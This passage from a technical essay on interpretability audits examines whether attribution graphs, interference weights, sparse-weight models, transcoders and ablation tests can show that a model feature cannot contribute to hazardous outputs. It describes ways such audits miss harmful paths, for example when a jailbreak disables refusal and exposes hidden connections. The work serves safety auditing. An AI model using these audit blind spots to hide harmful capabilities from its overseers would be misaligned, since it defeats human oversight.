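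Inhibition is a worse problem, because a feature that always succeeds in suppressing its target is never active at the same time as it. In the earlier example, $u$ subtracts 2.5 from the pre-activation of a refusal feature $c$ and keeps $c$ below its threshold. If this happens whenever $u$ is active, ERA and TWERA are both exactly zero, even though the virtual weight is strongly negative and may be why the model doesn't refuse. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that filters based on co-occurrence will miss such connections. They also found that many extremely small virtual weights have high TWERA scores, so TWERA changes which connections look important as well as removing interference.

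Another approach is to study only the features that are active on a narrow set of prompts. For addition, the researchers kept the features active on at least 10 of 10,000 problems, and most of the connections among them were interpretable. They also report that the inputs to Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for harmful requests include features for many specific categories of harm. An auditor could use such a list to find features that deserve attention. But to clear a feature, the auditor would have to know in advance every domain where it could be dangerous.

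Both filters cover only the route through the residual stream. An auditor could include attention by calculating a separate virtual weight for every head, but would still need to know when each head attends from one position to the other. Chains of several heads would also need their own virtual weights.

### A small model measured in detail

In a large model, nobody can measure directly what every virtual weight does. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes an attempt on a transformer small enough to make this nearly possible. The model has one layer, four attention heads, a residual stream of 256 dimensions and 2.9 million parameters. The researchers trained a transcoder with 4,096 features on its MLP layer, then wrote out the connections among tokens, positions, features and output logits. Because the model has no normalization, each of these is a fixed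 product of matrices. There are about 331 million virtual weights, in six families:

| From | To | Through attention? |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens and positions | Logits | No |
| Tokens and positions | Features | No |
| Features | Logits | No |
| Tokens and positions | Logits | Yes |
| Tokens and positions | Features | Yes |
| Pairs of tokens or positions | Attention scores | These determine where the heads attend |

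The researchers scored the weights in two ways. A weight's *effectiveness* estimates how much removing it would change the model's output probabilities, measured as a KL divergence:

$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

Here $a$ lists what the weight adds to each logit, and the variance is taken over the model's output probabilities $p$. If a weight $w$ leads straight to one logit $j$, and its source has activity $s$, this simplifies to

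$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big]$$

A large weight can therefore have little effect if its target is always improbable. Adding 3 to the logit of a token with a probability of one in a million gives a value of about 0.0000045 on that input, while adding 0.5 to the logit of a token with a probability of 30% gives about 0.026.

*Helpfulness* is the average rise in the model's prediction loss when the researchers remove the weight. A weight with negative helpfulness is "harmful" in the sense that the model would predict text better without it. Neither term refers to danger, so a connection that helps the model predict the next line of a bomb recipe counts as helpful.

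In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN". But the largest virtual weight directly from "IN" to the logits promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from the same token, and its small effect makes the predictions worse. Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead puts plausible capitalized endings at the top, with "T" first and "E" second.

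Size isn't always misleading. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights promote pieces of Chinese characters and are quite helpful. Effectiveness also doesn't always remove the interference. In a feature for the ends of words in French and other European languages, harmful weights remain mixed in with helpful ones even at fairly high effectiveness.

The measure handles inhibition better than ERA does because, for connections into a feature, it recalculates whether the feature would be active without the weight. One feature in the small model is strongly active only on newline tokens, mostly in code, although its virtual weight from the newline token is unremarkable. The effective weights are negative ones from other whitespace tokens. Attention gives the feature similar input on all of these tokens, and the negative weights keep it inactive on the ones that aren't newlines.

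The researchers estimated the helpfulness of 1,111 weights, chosen to cover the whole range of effectiveness. The most effective weights were all helpful, and in each family the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, but the model was still dense. In a separate random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. Preserving 90% of the total helpfulness would require keeping about 2.4% of the virtual weights, or 8 million, and preserving 99% would require 13.6%, or 45 million. Both counts exceed the original model's 2.9 million parameters. The researchers suspect that a better way of scoring the weights would not help much, and that the field needs a different set of features.

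An auditor could mistake a connection that serves only a rare trigger phrase for interference, because effectiveness is an average over training text, here about 537 million tokens. Suppose a connection changes the output by 0.1 nats, but only on one token in a billion. Its effectiveness is $10^{-10}$, just below the cutoff of about $1.3 \times 10^{-10}$ for removing 70% of the weights.

A low score can also reflect what the rest of the model is doing. The "utions" weight has little effect because other paths make "utions" improbable. A weight that promotes a harmful answer could be ineffective for the same reason if the model nearly always refuses. That weight would start to matter once a jailbreak weakened the refusal.

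Removing a virtual weight changes only the analysis. The weight is a product of shared matrices, so no edit to the model's parameters deletes it alone. The deployed model keeps all of its interference weights, including those an auditor has decided to ignore.

### Whether an auditor can ignore interference

Olah and colleagues think interference weights can probably be ignored in alignment work, or at least matter much less than the useful weights. They regard interference as essentially noise, because training didn't favor these connections and further training would mostly remove them if the model had a dimension for every feature. On this view, a harmful goal acquired in training should show up in weights that training favored.

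But they add that the claim "warrants serious scrutiny" and that they aren't fully convinced of it. Interference weights are real connections in the model that people use, so an attacker could exploit them whether or not training favored them. One hypothesis is that these weights are among the causes of *adversarial examples*, inputs designed to make a model fail.

I expect that whether an auditor can ignore interference depends on what they mean by "benign". If they mean that $u$ plays no part in a harmful strategy the model has learned, ignoring interference is reasonable, provided that they can tell it from a rarely used circuit. But auditors usually use the no-path argument to support a stronger claim, that $u$ cannot contribute to a hazardous output. They then have to count interference, because an attacker may be able to activate $u$ together with features that never accompany it in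 ordinary text.

Even for the weaker claim, the two definitions that Olah and colleagues propose take a lot of computation to apply. One compares each weight with the value it would have in a model with no need for superposition, and the other removes each weight and measures the loss. The researchers expect that large models may eventually need dictionaries with billions of features, so either calculation would involve an enormous number of feature pairs. They suggest applying the definitions to a small number of weights in a large model to check how well measures that need less computation, such as TWERA, perform. Applying them to only a few weights would also suit an auditor with one feature and a short list of hazard features.

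### Models trained to have few connections

Developers could avoid much of this if they trained models whose unused weights were exactly zero. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers this way on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. They began with dense matrices and gradually lowered the share of nonzero weights, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also limited activations so that about a quarter were nonzero at each point in the network.

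In these models, a neuron reads from and writes to only a few channels of the residual stream, and many neurons and channels correspond to simple concepts. One circuit determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quote. One neuron detects an opening quote, another distinguishes the two types, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. The four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. An auditor could inspect the other 32 by hand.

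Reading the weights also allowed the researchers to predict failures on unusual inputs. A different circuit works out how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole context. The average should fall as the list gets longer, so the researchers expected the model to underestimate the depth of long nested lists, and it did. Adding unmatched brackets in a comment made the model overestimate the depth. The long-list attack also worked on dense models of similar ability. Graphs for ordinary prompts might never have revealed this weakness.

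A zero weight rules out one direct connection, but ruling out every path is much harder. Suppose each layer has 2,048 channels and 8,192 neurons, and each neuron reads from four channels and writes to four. On average, 16 neurons per layer read each channel. A single neuron can reach about 64 neurons in the next layer, and through them up to about 4,000 in the layer after that. Within a few layers, it has a path to almost everything later in the network. The bracket circuit is already harder to isolate than the quote circuit because its six channels have 283 connections, and components that the simplified description leaves out have another 1,217.

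Features can influence one another without a weight connecting them. Normalization lets them do so indirectly, and because the models keep only the largest quarter of the values at many points, one feature can displace another, as in Cross-Layer TopK. A strict claim that no path exists would have to account for these effects too.

When a path does exist, the auditor needs to know when its weights matter. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether a short rule could describe when a single weight matters. They removed the weight, collected the tokens on which the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a small Python function to describe them. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid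 at most 25%. They then repeated both tests on ten new samples of text.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse code model | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps a lot, but most of the nonzero weights still have no reliable description. The share that can be described may be higher than measured, since the rules could refer only to nearby tokens, not to meanings. But all the new text came from the same kind of source as the old, so a rule that passed might still fail on a jailbreak prompt.

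Gao and colleagues estimate that their models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. Modern chips are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros waste most of that capacity. The researchers haven't managed to scale the method beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match frontier models.

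They therefore tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one by training the sparse model together with *bridges*, maps that translate activations between the two models before each attention and MLP layer. In a test on the quote task, they changed the channel for the quote type in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to produce the other quote. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. Gao and colleagues suggest that a bridged sparse model trained only on a narrow subject, such as deception or refusal, could be useful in a safety case. But the dense model may still contain a connection whose weight is zero in the sparse model.

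### Zero weights and pruned connections

The small circuits in these experiments come from two separate operations. First, training sets most weights to zero, which removes those connections from the model for every input. Then the researchers search for the smallest set of components that can do a particular task, holding all the others at their average values. The components left out of the circuit still have nonzero weights and still operate when the full model runs. They were left out only because the task's loss stayed low when they were held at their averages.

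The pruned circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models with the same prediction loss, and removing a circuit from the full model badly damaged the model's performance on the task. Both results suggest that the circuits contain important components. An auditor who wants to clear a component outside the circuit needs a different test. Gao and colleagues discuss one called *causal scrubbing*, which requires that any supposedly irrelevant component can take any value it has on ordinary text without affecting the result. In their early experiments, this test was much harder to satisfy than one that fixes the component at its average, and they say their circuits are not fully faithful by this standard.

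The researcher Jacob Drori replicated the work with models trained on simple stories. The circuits were again small and interpretable, but, as *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* notes, they could be unfaithful to the model's own computation. Several of Drori's experiments bear directly on the no-path argument:

- Drori gave the pruning method a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. It found a circuit of about 30 components that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10. A search that can remove thousands of components can evidently assemble a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use.
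- In the full model, one attention head attends strongly to the person's name. The pruned circuit contained none of the components that direct this attention. The head attended equally to every token and still worked, because the remaining components were active almost only on names. An auditor who relied on the circuit would have concluded that the missing components had no role.
- Another task involved two people, and the training prompts always paired a man with a woman. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits almost always failed when both people had the same gender, though the full model was right on 81% of those prompts. These circuits had apparently learned to look at the wrong person and choose the opposite pronoun.

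Drori set the removed components to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Using zeros usually gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. The results also count against the pruning method and are little evidence about whether training with sparse weights is worthwhile, since a weight that is zero in the model stays zero under any pruning method.

An auditor who reads that a connection is "zero" should find out where the zero is and on which inputs it holds. The answer differs for two other methods that also aim at sparse connections:

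| Method | What is zero | On which inputs | In the model people use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse training | A weight | All | Yes |
| Pruning after training | A component's variation | The task's prompts | No |
| Sparse attention | Attention between two positions | The current one | Yes, if developers deploy the sparse version |
| Sparsely connected transcoders | A virtual weight | All | No |

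### Sparse attention and sparse transcoders

Making attention sparse takes much less compute than making all the weights sparse. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026) start with an ordinary trained model and add a gate to every connection between a query position $i$ and a key position $j$. The gate is open with probability $\sigma(\mathbf{q}_i^T\mathbf{k}_j)$, where $\sigma$ turns the match between the query and key vectors into a number between 0 and 1. A closed gate lets nothing through. Further training then reduces the number of open gates while the model's prediction loss stays below a set limit.

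| Model | Loss before | Loss after | Attention connections still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.48 | 3.501 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.24 | 2.287 | 0.44% |

OLMo's scores on standard benchmarks stayed close to the original ones. Simple tasks also needed far fewer components. When GPT-2 copied a sequence of letters, 61 attention heads accounted for 90% of its preference for the right answer in the original model, compared with nine in the sparse one.

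The method also makes attribution graphs easier to examine. Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 to find which attention connections carried each edge. In the sparse version, about 16 times fewer pairs of positions within heads accounted for 90% of an edge, and computing one graph took minutes instead of hours. When the model completed "The opposite of 'large' is" with "small", five heads carried most of the effect from the "large" features to the answer, compared with more than forty in the original. The researchers could then check which features had shaped the queries and keys of those five. An auditor looking for an effect of $u$ on attention would have similarly few heads to check.

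But the gates depend on the input, so a connection that is closed on one prompt can open on another, and $u$ itself may open it. The exact zeros make it easier to audit one prompt, but that audit doesn't cover other prompts. The sparse model is also a new model, so clearing a feature in it provides little evidence about the original. This matters less if developers deploy the sparse version instead.

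Sparsely connected transcoders fix some of the connections between the features themselves at zero. Drori developed a version for Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, that learns a mask alongside the dictionary. The mask keeps some virtual weights and sets the others to zero on every input, so each feature depends on only a few earlier ones. Because the mask doesn't rely on co-activation statistics, it can keep an inhibitory connection that ERA would miss. Drori also included features for the outputs of attention layers, though the attention patterns still came from the original model.

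In the run Drori examined most closely, a typical feature had about 100 incoming connections. Many of the features and connections were interpretable, but reconstruction was poor, partly because a large share of the dictionary's features had stopped activating. Allowing more connections reduced the error only up to a point, since errors in early layers still accumulated in later ones. The mask changes only the replacement model. If it removes the connection from $u$ to a hazard feature, the replacement model has learned to work without it. In Pythia, $u$ still writes to the same residual stream, and later layers still read what it wrote.

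## Whether the graph matches the network, and tests by intervention

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, which may produce the network's outputs by a different mechanism. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares the problem to sorting algorithms, which can sort the same list by quite different steps. A replacement has *mechanistic faithfulness* to the extent that it responds to perturbations as the original model does. If the replacement lacks this faithfulness, even an unpruned graph with no error nodes can omit a path that exists in the network.

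Matching outputs are weak evidence of faithfulness, but researchers sometimes rely on them. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) compares circuits in models of four sizes and finds none of the circuits it calls extractive in the smallest, which has 0.6 billion parameters. The replacement model predicted the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time, which the paper takes to rule out a poor decomposition as the reason for their absence. But a replacement that skips a step in the original's computation can match its outputs just as well. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* proposes a stricter standard that requires a change to the replacement to have the same effect as the same change to the original.

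### A transcoder that skips a step

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a network whose mechanism is known because the researchers set its weights by hand. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. Each input is $+1$ or $-1$. The first MLP layer has four neurons:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

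The second layer has one neuron, which combines them:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

If $a$ and $c$ are $+1$ and $b$ and $d$ are $-1$, then $e$ and $g$ are 1, $f$ and $h$ are 0, and $i$ is 1. If $c$ and $d$ are equal instead, $g$ is also 0, so $i$ is 0. Each of the nine values has its own dimension in the residual stream, so there is no superposition.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly but never activated a second-layer feature. Instead, eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table. Four of them each detect one of the input combinations that make the expression true, and they write the final answer directly to the second layer's output. The other four each detect that one of the XORs is false. In the real network, the second layer depends on the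 first layer's results, and cutting the connection between them breaks the computation. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network did learn the second step, and their second-layer features read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$.

Suppose that $i$ is the hazardous output and an auditor wants to clear $e$, perhaps after finding it with another dictionary. On the input above, the network and the replacement respond differently when the auditor removes $e$:

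| | $i$ in the network | $i$ in the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 1 | 1 |
| $e$ set to 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the network, removing $e$ lowers the sum to 1, so $i$ becomes 0. In the replacement, a feature that reads the original inputs has already written $i$, so $e has no path to it. The auditor would clear a feature that the hazardous output depends on completely. The earlier checks would all miss this mistake because the network has no attention layers and there is no reconstruction error, so the replacement score is 1.0 and the conservative bound adds nothing.

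The training objective encourages this shortcut. The sparsity penalty depends on the norm of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors, and concatenating nine vectors of equal norm only triples the norm. One feature that writes to nine layers therefore incurs at most about three times the penalty of a feature that writes to one, while nine separate features would incur nine times the penalty. The penalty also levels off for strongly active features, so the extra decoder vectors add even less to it.

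### Signs of skipping in GPT-2 and Gemma 2

If cross-layer transcoders take such shortcuts in language models, their early layers should do a larger share of the computation than those of per-layer transcoders. The researchers trained both types on GPT-2 small, adding together the losses of all layers for each. The first layer of the cross-layer version often had more than three times as many active features as later ones, while the number was similar at every layer of the per-layer version.

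They also compared attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B, using existing dictionaries. With cross-layer transcoders, nearly all of the contribution to the most likely next token came from features in the first two layers. With per-layer transcoders, the contribution built up steadily over the whole network.

In one case, the two dictionaries produced different explanations of the same answer. The MIT software license contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and Gemma predicts "sell" from memory. The per-layer graph includes features for lists of present-tense verbs, which work together with features for forms of the word "sell". The verb features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts that contained such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Steering against them changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a made-up license. The researchers found no counterpart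 to these features in the cross-layer graph, where the answer seemed to come almost directly from the input words. An auditor who used only the cross-layer graph would have no reason to think the verb features mattered.

The researchers call this evidence preliminary, because nobody knows Gemma's true mechanism. The model might have memorized the phrase, in which case the intermediate step is an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. The steering result counts against this, since the verb features affect text that the model can't have memorized, but it doesn't prove that they normally produce "sell" in the license. The toy network may also exaggerate the problem, because it has only 16 inputs and a lookup table for a realistic task might need too many features.

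Critics also questioned whether it matters which mechanism the transcoder learned, since a single layer can compute the toy function. One critic cared about unfaithfulness only if it led to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing values other than $+1$ and $-1$. The researchers replied that two mechanisms can agree even on unfamiliar inputs, and that a transcoder is meant to show how the original model solved the task. An auditor has a simpler reason to care, because the replacement wrongly predicts, on an input from its own training data, that removing $e$ will have no effect.

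It is less clear how to fix the problem. The researchers suggest penalizing each layer's decoder vector separately, which would remove the discount for writing to many layers. Someone who tried this on Qwen 3 reported little change in how active features were spread across layers, so the discount may not be the whole explanation. Per-layer transcoders aren't a complete solution either, because they can also be unfaithful and their longer paths run into more error nodes.

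Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested a cross-layer transcoder on a known GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Researchers had previously identified neurons in it that suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it. The transcoder found relevant features, but the one with the most influence on the answer "18" mostly promoted large numbers regardless of the starting year. It could promote 62 even when the war began in 1790. Other features may together compensate for this, but an auditor who asked what this feature does would still get a different answer from one who studied the neurons.

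### How well graphs predict interventions

Ameisen and colleagues tested whether their graphs predict what happens in the original model. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and measured how much downstream features changed. The Spearman correlation between influence in the graph and measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In the examples they plotted, relatively few pairs of features combined low influence with a large effect, the combination that would mislead an auditor.

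This is good evidence that influence scores track real effects, but it isn't enough to show that a particular feature is benign. If the two rankings followed a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.72 would mean that about 4% of the pairs in the top tenth by measured effect had below-median influence. The test also measured effects on other features, but an auditor needs to know the effect on a hazard target. In a separate test, influence predicted changes in the model's whole output distribution better than direct edges or activation strength did. But the whole distribution mostly reflects likely tokens, and a harmful token may be very unlikely.

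In another experiment, the researchers made the same change to the original model and to the local replacement model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized mean squared error of about 0.4. A similarity of 0.8 means that about 36% of the squared length of the original model's change is perpendicular to the replacement model's change.

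The discrepancies grew over later layers. The predicted direction of the change became gradually less accurate, while its predicted size could become very wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. The researchers suspect this happens because the local replacement model doesn't recalculate the normalization denominators. Graphs should therefore be most reliable for features a layer or two before the target, and least reliable for early features whose effects pass through many layers. An auditor might choose a larger dictionary to reduce reconstruction error, but this could make predictions about interventions worse.

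### Patching experiments that repeat the graph's assumptions

Researchers usually check a graph by changing a feature's activity and measuring what happens. Cross-layer features complicate this. Suppose a feature in layer 1 writes to layers 2 and 3, and in the original model layer 3's output partly depends on layer 2's. If researchers add the feature's vectors at both layers while the model runs, they count part of its effect twice.

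Ameisen and colleagues avoid double counting with *constrained patching*. They choose a range of layers, calculate in advance what the MLP outputs in that range should be after the change, and hold them at those values. The model runs normally after the range. But holding the outputs fixed also blocks indirect effects within the range. If the range covers layers 1 to 5, a change that activates a feature in layer 3 can't spread further through the MLPs in layers 4 and 5.

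*Iterative patching* recalculates the features within the range, so it includes those indirect effects. However, each recalculation encodes and decodes the features again, and the errors can cascade. The researchers prefer constrained patching for checking particular connections because it makes a more precise change.

Constrained patching confirms direct edges almost automatically. An edge from $u$ to a later feature comes from $u$'s decoder vectors, the frozen attention patterns and the later feature's encoder vector. The experiment changes the same decoder vectors, keeps the same attention patterns and measures the response of the same encoder. If the patching range ends at the later feature's layer, the result must match the graph. Ameisen and colleagues point this out and say the real test is whether the effects spread onward as the graph predicts.

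Likewise, an auditor who finds no edge from $u$ to $H$ and then sees no direct effect under constrained patching has done the same calculation twice.

These experiments keep attention patterns fixed, so they also can't detect a feature that works only by redirecting attention. Its effect appears only if the auditor lets the model recalculate its attention.

### Removing the feature from the original model

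A better check uses the original model instead of the replacement model. The auditor subtracts $u$'s contribution from the residual stream and lets all the later layers recompute. The change in $H$ then includes effects through attention, computation that the dictionary missed, and steps that a transcoder skipped. In the toy network, setting $e$ to 0 would reveal its effect on $i$. The test needs only one extra forward pass per prompt. For a cross-layer feature, the auditor has to choose where to make the change, and can try several ranges of layers and report the largest effect.

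If $H$ changes substantially, the auditor can't clear the feature. If it doesn't, the feature may still matter, because something else may be enough to produce $H$ without it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this with two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same time. Either rock would have broken the bottle by itself, so removing one makes no difference, and testing the rocks separately would suggest that neither was a cause.

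Two features can behave in the same way. Suppose $u$ and $v$ each have an activity of 0 or 1, and

$$p = \mathrm{ReLU}(u+v), \qquad q = \mathrm{ReLU}(u+v-1), \qquad z_H = 4(p-q)$$

The logit $z_H$ is 4 if one or both features are active and 0 otherwise. When both are active, removing only one leaves the logit unchanged, but removing both lowers it by 4. The gradient with respect to $u$ is also zero, so attribution patching would miss the effect too.

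An attribution graph can do better here. With both features active, $p$ contributes $+8$ to the logit and $q$ contributes $-4$. Ignoring the constant, $u$ supplies half the input to each, so its influence score is 0.5. Graphs and ablations miss different things, so an auditor should use both and investigate the feature if either suggests a problem.

Mueller recommends adding a feature where it is inactive as well as removing it where it is active. This finds the OR rule, because adding $u$ when neither feature is active raises the logit by 4. But some rules pass both tests:

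| When $H$ rises | Remove $u$ when all the features are active | Add $u$ when none is active |
|---|---|---|
| $u$ or $v$ is active | No change | $H$ rises |
| $u$ and $v$ are both active | $H$ falls | No change |
| At least two of $u$, $v$ and $w$ are active | No change | No change |

In the last row, $u$ determines the outcome whenever exactly one of the other two features is active. The auditor would need a prompt where this happens.

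Exact redundancy of this kind may be rare. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet shown it in a large language model for causes that act at the same time. When several components promote the same output, their effects usually add up, so removing one has a measurable effect.

There is better evidence for backup components, which take over when another component stops working. Researchers have found attention heads that do this, and they call a similar response in later layers the *Hydra effect*. A backup can hide the effect of removing $u$ when $u$ is the main cause, and removing $u$ has no effect when $u$ is itself the backup and the main component still works. The auditor can partly correct for compensation by rerunning the test with the later layers held at their original outputs. That version measures only the direct effect on $H$ and misses features that act through other components,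 so a feature should pass both versions.

A safeguard can also hide a feature's harmful effect, just as the two effects of birth control pills on thrombosis can cancel out. A feature could promote a harmful answer and also activate the features that make the model refuse. Removing that feature on ordinary prompts would change nothing, but the feature could lead to a harmful answer if a jailbreak disabled the refusal.

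Even without a backup, a single feature may be too small a part of the mechanism for changing it alone to affect the output. Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal activity to change an output, because setting them to zero wasn't enough. They also changed groups of similar features together. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) tried to overcome the image generator FLUX.1's tendency to give certain objects a particular color. Changing several features chosen from an attribution graph worked more often than changing the target feature alone, even though the total size of the intervention was the same. People judged the images without knowing which intervention had produced them.

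An auditor should test interventions at several strengths, in both directions, and on groups of related features. Very strong interventions can create internal states that no real prompt produces, so an effect that appears only at 20 times a feature's usual maximum is weak evidence of danger. The auditor should report the strength at which the output first changes.

### Features that can cause what they don't detect

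An auditor learns nothing from ablating a feature that wasn't active. A feature can also be inactive when a concept is present, even though steering along its direction would produce that concept. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, studied this in a small artificial model whose true features were known. The model represented 22 of them well, using only eight dimensions. Bal trained sparse autoencoders on the model and found the dictionary unit whose direction best matched each feature. Bal then tested whether that unit was active when the feature was present, and what happened after switching it off or steering along its direction.

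In a well-trained autoencoder, 2 of the 22 matching units were never active when their feature was present, although their directions matched almost perfectly. In the first run with a deliberately poor autoencoder, 17 of 22 units were inactive in this way, but most of these were poor matches. In a more controlled run, 3 of 18 well-matched units were inactive.

Some units in the controlled run were inactive because the artificial model had stored some pairs of features in opposite directions along the same line, and the autoencoder had learned one unit for each pair. A unit's activity can't go below zero, so each of these units was active for one feature of its pair and inactive for the other. Switching off a unit that was already inactive had exactly zero effect on the second feature. But when Bal pushed along the unit's direction with the correct sign, the second feature's output changed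 143 to 310 times as much as the other outputs did on average.

An auditor could ablate a unit on every prompt that contains a dangerous concept, see no effect, and conclude that the unit is benign even though its direction can strongly produce that concept. It would help to report how often the unit was active during the test, which shows whether the ablation had any activity to remove, and to steer with both positive and negative multiples of the unit's direction.

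The evidence from real models is still thin. Bal applied the method to one layer of GPT-2 small with 83 concepts. Only seven concepts matched a unit well enough to meet a looser standard, and one of those seven units was never active when its concept was present. He tested the units one at a time, so the results don't cover combinations of units.

### Limits on what a search can miss

An auditor can test one feature in the original model with a few runs, but testing every component takes far too many. On a 1,024-token prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations, and each would need its own forward pass. To clear many components at once, the auditor has to estimate their effects and then bound how much the estimates could have missed.

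AtP*, a method from Kramár and colleagues, improves the estimates in two ways. Ordinary attribution patching is inaccurate when attention is close to 0 or 1, so AtP* recalculates the attention pattern after each change to a query or key and uses gradients only from that point on. It also repeats the estimate with the gradient blocked at one layer at a time, then averages the absolute values, which makes direct and indirect effects less likely to cancel. Each change revealed important components that ordinary attribution patching had ranked too low.

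These fixes don't guarantee that nothing is missing, so the researchers added the test with random subsets described earlier. To check whether a component $n$ outside the top-ranked group could have an effect as large as $\theta$, they calculate

$$t_n = \frac{\theta - |\bar{i}_n^{+} - \bar{i}_n^{-}|}{s_n}$$

where $\bar{i}_n^{+}$ and $\bar{i}_n^{-}$ are the average effects of replacing subsets with and without $n$, and $s_n$ is the standard error of the difference. A large $t_n$ makes an effect of size $\theta$ implausible.

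Suppose the estimated difference is 0.02 and the standard error is 0.01. With many samples, 99% confidence requires a $t_n$ of about 2.33, so the upper limit is $0.02 + 2.33 \times 0.01 \approx 0.043$. With the same standard error, a component with an estimated difference of zero would still have a limit of 0.023. Halving the standard error takes about four times as many runs. The limit for the whole group is the largest of the individual limits. It needs no correction for the number of components, because the group result can be wrong only if the test is wrong about a particular component that has a large effect.

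The bound limits a specific quantity, and an auditor could easily read too much into it:

- It covers only the chosen components, output measure and pairs of prompts.
- It limits the average effect over the pairs of prompts, which can hide a large effect on one of them. Positive and negative effects on different prompts can also cancel.
- It measures what happens after later components have compensated.
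- It assumes that the measurements are close to normally distributed.

The random subsets can also help test a single feature for redundancy. The auditor removes a random half of the other active features, runs the model with and without $u$, and repeats this with many subsets. Under the OR rule, $v$ is missing in about half of the runs, and in those runs removing $u$ lowers the logit by 4. The average effect is therefore 2, although removing $u$ alone has no effect. The test also works for the rule that requires two of three features, because exactly one of the other two remains in half of the runs.

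The test works less well when $u$ has many backups. If ten other features could each replace $u$, all ten would be missing in only about one run in 1,024. Removing half of the active features also disrupts the model severely, so an auditor who finds an effect this way should look for a realistic prompt on which the same features are inactive.
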